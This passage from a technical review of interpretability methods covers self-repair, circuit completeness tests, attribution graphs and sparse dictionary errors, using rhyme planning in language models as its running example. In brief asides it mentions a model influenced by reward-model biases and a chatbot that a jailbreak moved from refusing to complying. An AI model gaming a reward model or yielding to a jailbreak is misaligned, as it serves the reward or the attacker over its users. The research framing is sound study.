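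The researchers expected the model to fail when they knocked out all the name movers at once, but the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads copied the name instead, and the researchers called the eight most influential "backup name movers". Four of these had closely resembled name movers before the knockout, but the others had behaved differently. One seemed to track the subjects of clauses, and someone who studied only the intact model might not have recognised that head as a possible replacement.

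The paper suggested that dropout might be responsible, because this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one layer's attention output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

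Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If removing a head takes away a contribution of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

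Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from a rescaling step before the output, in which the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the output, even without a backup mechanism.

More recent work questions whether the rest involves standby components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models to judge statements true or false. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. They then varied the core's signal gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no information (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed. Most followed a straight line:

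E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly and in which direction the contribution changes with the core's signal. A standby component should do nothing until the signal has weakened enough and then switch on, which would give a bent line. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 cases, and negative in 52 of those, which Ahmad and colleagues call "counterweights". These oppose the core in normal operation and stop opposing it when its signal is removed.

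Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely, but Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found one. Their evidence is strong for true/false judgements, and seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task fit the same pattern. However, they chose the 81 directions because of their connection to words meaning true or false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the pattern accounts for the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text.

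If a model still rhymes after researchers remove a planning mechanism, it may have a second one. But the removal may instead have weakened a component that had been offsetting the mechanism, or caused the model to rescale its remaining activations, so that the other influences on the rhyme were enough to produce it. A behaviour that survives a removal is therefore a reason to search further, but does not prove that the model has another planning mechanism.

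The true/false experiments also show that a real and important mechanism can account for only part of a model's behaviour. The core neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. In Llama-3-8B, reversing the signal of the single core neuron reduced the combined margin in favour of the right answers from 7.78 to 3.67, so the model still favoured the right answers overall.

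### Testing whether a circuit is complete

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposes a formal test for missing mechanisms. Researchers knock out everything outside the circuit they have found and compare its average score on the task with the whole model's. The circuit is faithful if the two scores are close. The name circuit reaches 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

Faithfulness can't detect the redundant pathways in the earlier example. A circuit that contains only A scores 0.9, exactly like the full model. The paper therefore adds a completeness criterion. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

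|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where "∖ K" means "with K removed". The circuit should go on behaving like the model when both lose the same parts. If C contains only A, let K be A as well. The circuit is now empty and scores 0.1, but the model still has B and scores 0.9. The difference of 0.8 reveals that something is missing. Adding B to the circuit closes the gap.

The difficulty is in the words "every subset". A circuit of 30 parts has 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. At one second per subset, testing them all would take 34 years. The researchers therefore sampled subsets in three ways:

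- They picked ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers.
- They built ten subsets step by step, each time adding the head that most increased the incompleteness score.

The random subsets and the whole classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the step-by-step search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually could not say what the heads had in common.

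Random sampling tends to miss such cases. Suppose a gap appears only when five particular parts are missing and five others are present. A random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting this condition, so ten random subsets would find the gap about 1% of the time. Searching for the worst case does much better, but it can also miss the worst subset because it adds one part at a time and never undoes an earlier choice.

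The paper also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some others. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to include the backup heads, but the random and class-based tests easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

Some later researchers use a test that takes less computation, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the model can still do the task. This would expose the missing pathway B, since the model keeps scoring 0.9 without A. But Chen and colleagues point out that a circuit can pass with only one connection from each AND gate, because removing that connection is enough to break the gate. Such a circuit could not do the task alone, so the removal test is useful only together with a test of faithfulness.

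Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the removal test into a statistical one. If a circuit performs all of a model's computation for a task, the rest of the model should contain no information about that task. With the circuit removed, the model's score on a prompt should then be statistically independent of the intact model's score on the same prompt. They applied this test to two circuits that programmers wrote into a network and four that researchers discovered in trained models.

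The hand-written circuits behaved as expected. Of the discovered circuits, only the "induction" circuit passed. It continues repeated sequences and was found in a small toy model. The circuits for names, for comparing years and for completing code documentation all failed, which means some information about the task remained elsewhere in the model after they were knocked out. Even a pass is limited evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real dependence.

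Some of the circuits also contained unnecessary parts. The researchers could remove around half of the connections in the year-comparison circuit without making it less faithful. A circuit can therefore contain unnecessary parts and still be incomplete, so its size is a poor guide to whether anything is missing.

### More than one explanation for the same behaviour

The completeness criterion assumes there is one right circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

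They first ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates that fitted its activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms. They therefore could not use a perfect result in an intervention test to determine which algorithm the network used.

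No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

The most obvious objection to this result is that it comes from toy networks with a trivial task and plenty of spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not appear in large language models, but argue that someone would need to show why. They also found that training a network on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, but those layers were also tiny, so this finding adds little evidence about language models.

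Another reply is that many of the 85 circuits are nearly the same. The XOR network has only 18 connections between neurons, so the circuits must overlap heavily, and some may be slightly different selections from a single computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) addresses this by defining a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits both reproduce the model's behaviour but share few connections. This would be a much more serious problem for a claim that a circuit is the only one, because the second circuit could not be a minor variation on the first.

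*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence from real language models. It tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families, using ordinary questions. Alternative sets of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If the same is true of planning, a mechanism that looks unique on easy couplets may have alternatives on harder ones.

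If an explanation predicts what a model will do and lets people control it, it can be useful without being the only valid one. Someone who wants to change a rhyme can reasonably ignore the others. But such an explanation isn't enough to show that the model has no other way to plan, because that claim is about everything the explanation leaves out.

The number of mechanisms researchers count depends on how finely they divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for six tasks, measuring the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in at least one of them. In Gemma-2 models, with one method of choosing the parts, the overlap between any two tasks was between 0.62 and 1.00 when the parts were whole components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for the name task were identical. When the parts were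 neurons, the overlap was never above 0.12. Two planning abilities could therefore look like one mechanism when researchers compare components and like two when they compare neurons.

### What would support exclusivity?

To show that a mechanism is the only source of a behaviour, researchers would need to establish that it accounts for the whole effect and that nothing takes over when they remove it. For rhyming, this means comparing four rates:

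- how often the intact model rhymes
- how often it rhymes when the found mechanism is its only source of information about the rhyme
- how often it rhymes without the mechanism
- how often its lines would rhyme by chance

If the model has only one lookahead mechanism, the first two rates should be about equal, and so should the last two. Researchers should also check that the model still writes coherent lines without the mechanism, to rule out general damage.

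Existing results on planning don't rule out other mechanisms. In Gemma-2-9B, up to 41% of the steering effect comes from parts of the model other than the two attention heads that Maar and colleagues identified. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" led to a line that still rhymed, ending in "habit", but the same mechanism may have used its other candidate. A stronger test would suppress every candidate word at the newline and count how many lines still rhyme. If the rate stayed well above chance, the model would have another source for its rhymes, such as a late lookup of the sound or a plan the tools had missed.

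A fall in the rate to chance would be more convincing if it occurred under different methods of removal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. If the rate stayed high, researchers could look for components whose contributions grew after the removal and remove those too. Varying the strength of the removal, as Ahmad and colleagues did, would help distinguish a standby mechanism from a counterweight.

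Ma and Rui's experiments on Gemma-3-27B come closest to showing that a plan has a single location. But patching the newline did not redirect the rhyme in 37% of samples, and it is unclear why. Some of those lines might not have rhymed under any conditions, and others might have taken their rhyme from somewhere else. Even a full explanation would apply only to couplets. If Hanna and Ameisen are right that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, researchers would have to repeat the test for articles, code and every other task in which a model might plan.

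## How much of a model's computation does an attribution graph explain?

To rule out other planning mechanisms, researchers need evidence about the parts of a model they haven't explained. Attribution graphs help because researchers can measure how much each graph leaves unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method used in the study of Claude's couplets and evaluated it on an 18-layer research model called 18L. In one representative graph, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the model's output back to the prompt through features. The meaning of this percentage depends on how the graph was built.

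### Building the graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ combines features from that layer and all earlier ones:

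ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

As with other sparse dictionaries, training balances sparsity against accuracy, measured here by comparing ŷ(ℓ) with the true output y(ℓ) at every layer. The largest dictionary for 18L had 10 million features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 5-million-feature dictionary for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

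A cross-layer transcoder makes attribution graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Models often repeat the same information across layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduces them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the original model may go through the intermediate steps, in which case the graph differs from the model's mechanism.

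Swapping the model's MLP layers for the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run on its own. For 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Errors in early layers also distort the input to later ones, so small errors can grow.

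A 50% match isn't good enough for studying a particular output. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in two ways:

- They record the attention patterns (each head's attention weights) from a run of the original model and hold them fixed. They also fix the denominators in the model's rescaling steps.
- At each layer and position, they calculate the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate and add it back as a constant. An error node in the graph represents this difference.

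The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. Hanna and Ameisen, who built their Qwen-3 graphs in a similar way, point out that this holds only for the prompt being analyzed, because the error terms differ for every input.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one node on another is linear. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

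A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold. For example, a feature might receive 3 from another feature, 1.5 from a token and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 5, and a tenth of it has no explanation.

In one of the paper's examples, 18L completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter in the right place. These first-letter features promote "DAG" both directly and through "say DAG" features.

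The last step is to prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that influence the output least. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read.

### Why an exact match isn't evidence of completeness

The outputs match because the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed. At every layer,

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

and this is true for any ŷ. A dictionary with no features at all would have ŷ = 0, the error nodes would contain the entire MLP output, and the match would still be perfect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the same point about error nodes. It also describes an earlier method, based on sparse autoencoders, in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The unexplained part was doing work that the model needed.

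A plan could be in the part of the computation that an attribution graph doesn't explain. Suppose a model stores the word "rabbit" at the newline, but the dictionary has no feature for it. The plan would then be inside an error node, which might have a strong edge to features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. The graph would show that something at the newline mattered, but not whether it was a planned word, a rhyme sound or something unrelated to the ending. Researchers also couldn't trace the plan further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

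Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the computation researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

### Two coverage scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the influence of features with that of error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges coming into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence between every pair of nodes, over paths of any length, is

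B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They then calculate two scores:

- **Completeness** is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

A simple chain shows the difference. A prompt token activates feature F, F activates feature G, and G promotes the output. F, G and the output each get 80% of their input from the step before and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, since that is the explained share at every node. The replacement score is lower because unexplained influence enters at each step:

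| Where the influence starts | Share of the influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Prompt token | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |
| Error node feeding F | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 |
| Error node feeding G | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.200 |

The replacement score is therefore 0.51. With ten steps instead of three, it would be 0.11, while completeness would stay at 0.80. So a plan that takes many internal steps would be much harder to trace from beginning to end than a simple association, even if the dictionary worked equally well at each step.

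For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Each row describes one graph, and both graphs are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". The researchers present the graphs as representative. They also averaged the scores over a larger set of prompts, but show those averages only in a plot.

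Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage in replacement score may come from shorter paths. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the input is explained at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% is explained over the whole path. With 78% at each of 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40%. These rough estimates are close to the reported scores, which suggests that the cross-layer transcoder explains each step about as well as per-layer transcoders do and mainly leaves fewer steps to explain. Some of that gain could be misleading if the original model takes the steps that the cross-layer transcoder skips.

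These scores and the 50% match come from 18L, not Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote the rabbit couplet. They may well be lower for Haiku, whose largest dictionary had a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% for 18L.

The name "replacement score" is also slightly confusing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of reconstruction and distinguishes it from how well a replacement model works as a whole, which depends on whether the replacement model, without error terms to correct it, makes the same predictions as the original. Researchers who want to use the replacement model to predict behaviour on new prompts need evidence that it does, and 50% agreement on the harder tokens is weak evidence.

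Both scores also measure the amount of influence regardless of what it does. Lindsey and colleagues found that many active features have obvious functions. In addition problems, for example, some features represent only that the text is about numbers, while others make the model more likely to output a number. The model needs these features, but they don't determine which number it gives. Similarly, a graph for a couplet could account for 80% of the input with features for "this is a poem" and "a noun comes next", while the computation that determined the rhyme was in the other 20%.

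### What pruning removes

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

They also compare different settings on another acronym, in which the model has to complete "IASG". Here the pruned nodes count as errors, so completeness falls as the graph gets smaller:

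| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 17 percentage points. This is reasonable for finding the main mechanism, but less so for checking whether a second one exists, because pruning removes nodes with little measured influence. In the chocolate soup example, the pathway from the reward-model biases was weak, yet steering against it changed the answer. A weak planning pathway could be equally important and still fall below the pruning threshold.

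The diagrams in papers are even simpler than the pruned graph. Researchers select part of the pruned graph and group similar features into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. Readers therefore can't assume that the path from "grab it" to "rabbit" accounts for 80% or 61% of the computation.

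Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is a judgement of how often the graphs were useful, not a measure of how much of the model's computation the graphs explained. Even in their successful case studies, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

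If attribution graphs give a satisfying account of one prompt in four, the published case studies come from that quarter, and planning may look different on the other prompts. The method would be more likely to fail on plans that use mechanisms the graphs represent poorly.

### Planning through attention

Researchers fix the attention patterns when they build an attribution graph, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. The coverage scores are calculated with those patterns taken as given, so whatever determined the patterns counts as neither explained nor error.

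Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. These show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared before, but not why the model attended to that word. A graph like this could have a replacement score close to 1 and still omit the mechanism that researchers wanted to understand.

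Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When the model picks "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C.

A plan could also work this way. Suppose a model has chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme, and this makes an attention head in the second line read from "carrot" instead of "grab". The information from "carrot" then promotes a word about food. The graph would have an edge from "carrot" to that word but none from "rabbit". This would be backward planning, but someone using the graph would probably attribute the food word to the poem's subject.

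An attribution graph could also miss forward planning. It may show that information about a rhyme reached the last position without showing why the model moved it there. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry much of the rhyme information to the newline. A standard attribution graph sums the contributions of all heads into one edge, so it wouldn't show which heads were involved or why they read from the rhyming word.

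Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to address this. Before the model converts them into weights, attention scores have a simple form. For a position q that is reading and a position k that it might read from,

score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. Kamath and colleagues replace each residual stream with a sum of features, plus a constant and an error term. Multiplying this out gives a separate contribution for every pair of features, and researchers can list the largest. They call these contributions QK attributions. They also work out how much each head contributes to each edge.

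In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the matching step of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a different option changed the model's choice.

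The original graphs could also miss why a model gives one answer rather than another. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says yes, and asked whether it is red, the model says no. The researchers found no clear evidence that it works out the colour of a banana and compares this with the colour in the question, as they had expected. In both versions, features on "banana" fed into the features that led to the answer, and it was unclear why they would lead to "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. The difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One set responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another responded when they didn't. An ordinary attribution graph would have combined both sets into the same kind of edge.

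This is a substantial improvement, but it has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, instead of transcoders, to separate the contributions of individual attention heads. This makes influence through the MLP layers nonlinear, so those edges may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the particular prompt. Two alternatives would have avoided this problem, but their errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

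The method also explains the attention score for only one position at a time. Positions compete for a head's attention, so researchers may need to know why the head didn't read from somewhere else. They can look this up, but the method doesn't pick out the important cases automatically. Error nodes still limit the explanation too, and in the multiple-choice example they hid the inputs from other positions that helped produce the "correct answer" feature.

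None of the paper's worked examples concerns planning. Applying the method to couplets would show whether features for a planned word influence which earlier tokens the model attends to as it writes the line. That would be a useful test of backward planning, especially in models where steering experiments have given conflicting results.

Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 additional training so that its heads read from fewer positions. Covering 90% of the attribution for an edge then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, the training may change how the model works, so a clear account of the sparse version doesn't establish what the original does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* searches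 unmodified language models for the small parts of a head's matching space that correspond to recognisable concepts. It describes the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

Attribution graphs contain only active features. But a model's output can depend on a feature being silent, if something suppressed it.

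In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default. A familiar name suppresses them, which allows the model to reply. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph for "basketball". The researchers discovered their role by comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Batkin", for which the features stay active.

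Planning could involve suppression in the same way. In the *accountant* example, the planned noun activates features that promote "an", but a model could get the same result by suppressing features that promote "a". If it suppressed them completely, the graph would show neither those features nor the path from *accountant* to the article, even though the planned noun had influenced the article. Similarly, a planned rhyme in a poem could suppress phrases that would lead to the wrong ending.

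An attribution graph includes an edge when one active feature weakens another without silencing it, but it omits suppression strong enough to silence the target feature.

Adding every inactive feature isn't practical, because only about 235 of the 30 million features in Haiku's largest dictionary are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing prompts, as with the two Michaels, or looking for features that would become active if researchers removed one other feature. The first approach requires a good guess about what to compare, so it is better for checking a suspected plan than for finding an unexpected one. The second needs less guesswork, but Ameisen and colleagues describe it only as a possibility. It could also miss a feature that two others suppress, because removing either one alone would leave it inactive.

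Studying connections across many prompts instead of one may not avoid the problem. Millions of features share the residual stream, and many of the connections between them have no practical effect. Researchers filter these out by checking which features are active together. But if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so this filter would remove the connections that matter here.

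### Long texts

An attribution graph usually explains one output token. Its size grows with the length of the text before that token, which makes long chains of thought difficult to analyse. At 235 active features per token, the graph for a single output after 10,000 tokens of text would have about 2.4 million feature nodes. Explaining every token in the text would require 10,000 graphs of increasing size.

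An attribution graph for a token near the end of an answer treats all the earlier text as input, including the words the model wrote itself. In the couplet, the plan for "rabbit" helped to produce "like", but a graph for "rabbit" treats "like" as part of the prompt and counts any influence from it as fully explained. Researchers need another graph, for "like", to see the plan's role in producing it. In a long chain of thought, a plan could affect an early sentence, which affects a later one, and so on, but each graph would show only the last step.

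One response is to divide the text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds graphs for one reasoning step at a time. A classifier then uses summary statistics from each graph, such as how much influence comes from error nodes, to check for mistakes in the reasoning. This can help find a faulty step without anyone reading the graph. It is less suited to finding a plan that spans several steps, because no single graph includes the connection between them.

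In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each node in the attribution graph then represents a feature across a whole turn instead of at one token. For ten turns totalling 250 tokens, analysed at four layers, this reduces the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to 5,000.

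They applied this method to Qwen-2.5-7B's activations as it processed a 14-turn chatbot conversation from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. The chatbot refused the user's requests, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. Before pruning, the graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. After pruning it and selecting nodes by hand, the researchers traced the nonsense to features for jailbreak attempts, and traced those to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. To check the method more generally, they altered features in 300 other conversations and compared the effects with the edges. The two agreed fairly well, but less so in longer conversations, and less for turn averages than for features at individual tokens.

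Turn averages are good for finding what a turn is about, but they can easily miss a brief plan. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "rabbit" as a planned word are active only on the newline, and in a turn of 100 tokens, one token contributes a hundredth of the average. Averages are therefore more promising for finding goals that the model represents throughout a turn than for finding the word-level plans that researchers have documented so far.

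### Coverage in newer open models

Researchers have since trained cross-layer transcoders for several open models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports replacement scores above 80% for both the original GPT-2 and its sparse version. The telephone graph scored 0.61, but the method hasn't necessarily improved by that much, because the models, prompts and dictionaries are all different, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

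*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Earlier dictionaries limited the number of active features indirectly, through a penalty, or allowed the same number in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues set one limit for the whole model, 360 features per token, and the dictionary learned during training how to divide them among the 36 layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 ended up with 12 to 14 features each, while the last layer averaged fewer than one. This dictionary had higher completeness and replacement scores than one trained with the penalty, with 20% fewer active features, but it still left about 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained.

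Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the same name can refer to different measurements. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the definitions of Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features and graphs. Under these definitions, the scores for a simplified graph count only the influence that passes through features a researcher or program has put into groups. A feature outside these groups lowers the score even if the dictionary represents it well, so a low score can mean that the dictionary missed part of the computation or that nobody has yet interpreted the features it found.

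## What can sparse dictionaries miss or misdescribe?

A sparse dictionary can leave out part of what a model computes. It can also reproduce the model's activations through steps the model doesn't take. Reconstruction error, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce, measures only what the dictionary leaves out. For their largest dictionaries, Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both figures are averages over layers, so the error may be higher in some layers.

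The 11.5% error measures distance between activations, and a small difference in activations can have a large effect on what the model does. The figure therefore doesn't mean that researchers have captured 88.5% of the computation.

### How a small error can hide a plan

Suppose the activation at the end of a line of poetry has two independent components, in directions at right angles to each other. One represents the subject of the poem and has a variance of 100. The other represents the rhyme the model has chosen. It is +2 for "rabbit" and −2 for "habit", equally often, so its variance is 4. A dictionary that reproduces the subject perfectly and omits the rhyme has an error of

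4 / (100 + 4) ≈ 3.8%

This error is far lower than that of either Anthropic dictionary, yet the reconstruction is the same for every planned rhyme. Another dictionary might reproduce the rhyme perfectly but only 90% of the variance in the subject. Its error would be 10/104, or 9.6%, so anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would pick the first dictionary, even though it loses the planned rhyme.

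The effect of an omission depends on how later layers use the missing part. If a later component reads the direction w, the omission changes its input by w · (y − ŷ), where y is the true activation and ŷ is the reconstruction. If the missing part encodes the rhyme and w points along that direction, the component loses the rhyme information. Reconstruction error doesn't depend on w, so it is the same whether or not any later component reads the missing part.

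Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4. The reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. They point out that this figure overstates the reconstruction's quality, because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They prefer to estimate the computing power needed to train a model with the same prediction loss, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed.

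Even this measure is an average over ordinary text, where very few tokens are rhymes. A dictionary that lost every planned rhyme and nothing else would barely change the average loss. To test whether a dictionary preserves planning, researchers would have to insert its reconstructions while the model writes couplets and see whether the lines still rhyme.

Reconstruction scores can even improve while a dictionary preserves less of the model's behaviour. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports this pattern as scale increased and attributes the better scores to growing variance in the activations. Reconstruction error is the squared error divided by that variance, so if the squared error stays at 10 while the variance rises from 50 to 200, the reconstruction error falls from 20% to 5%. These are one person's experiments, and they are not presented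 as establishing a general law.

### What the missing part contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the errors that dictionaries make, meaning the variation in activations they leave unexplained, which the paper calls "dark matter". Using several hundred published autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, it tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear map. The map typically explained about half of the variation in the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across dictionaries, which would not happen if the errors were random noise.

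In the example of the lost rhyme, the error is just the rhyme component of the activation, which a linear map can extract perfectly. So a concept that has its own direction but no feature in the dictionary should show up in the linearly predictable part of the error. This part should shrink as dictionaries grow and learn more features, and Engels and colleagues found that it does.

The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token was the same. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a dictionary has yet to learn. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one dictionary. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59%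 of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are too small to show that the nonlinear part is free of meaningful features.

When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This doesn't prove that the error contains a hidden mechanism, because a dictionary can create errors of its own. If it wrongly activates a feature for "fox", the error has to contain "minus fox" to cancel the mistake. Adding the error back would then improve the model's predictions without revealing anything the dictionary had missed.

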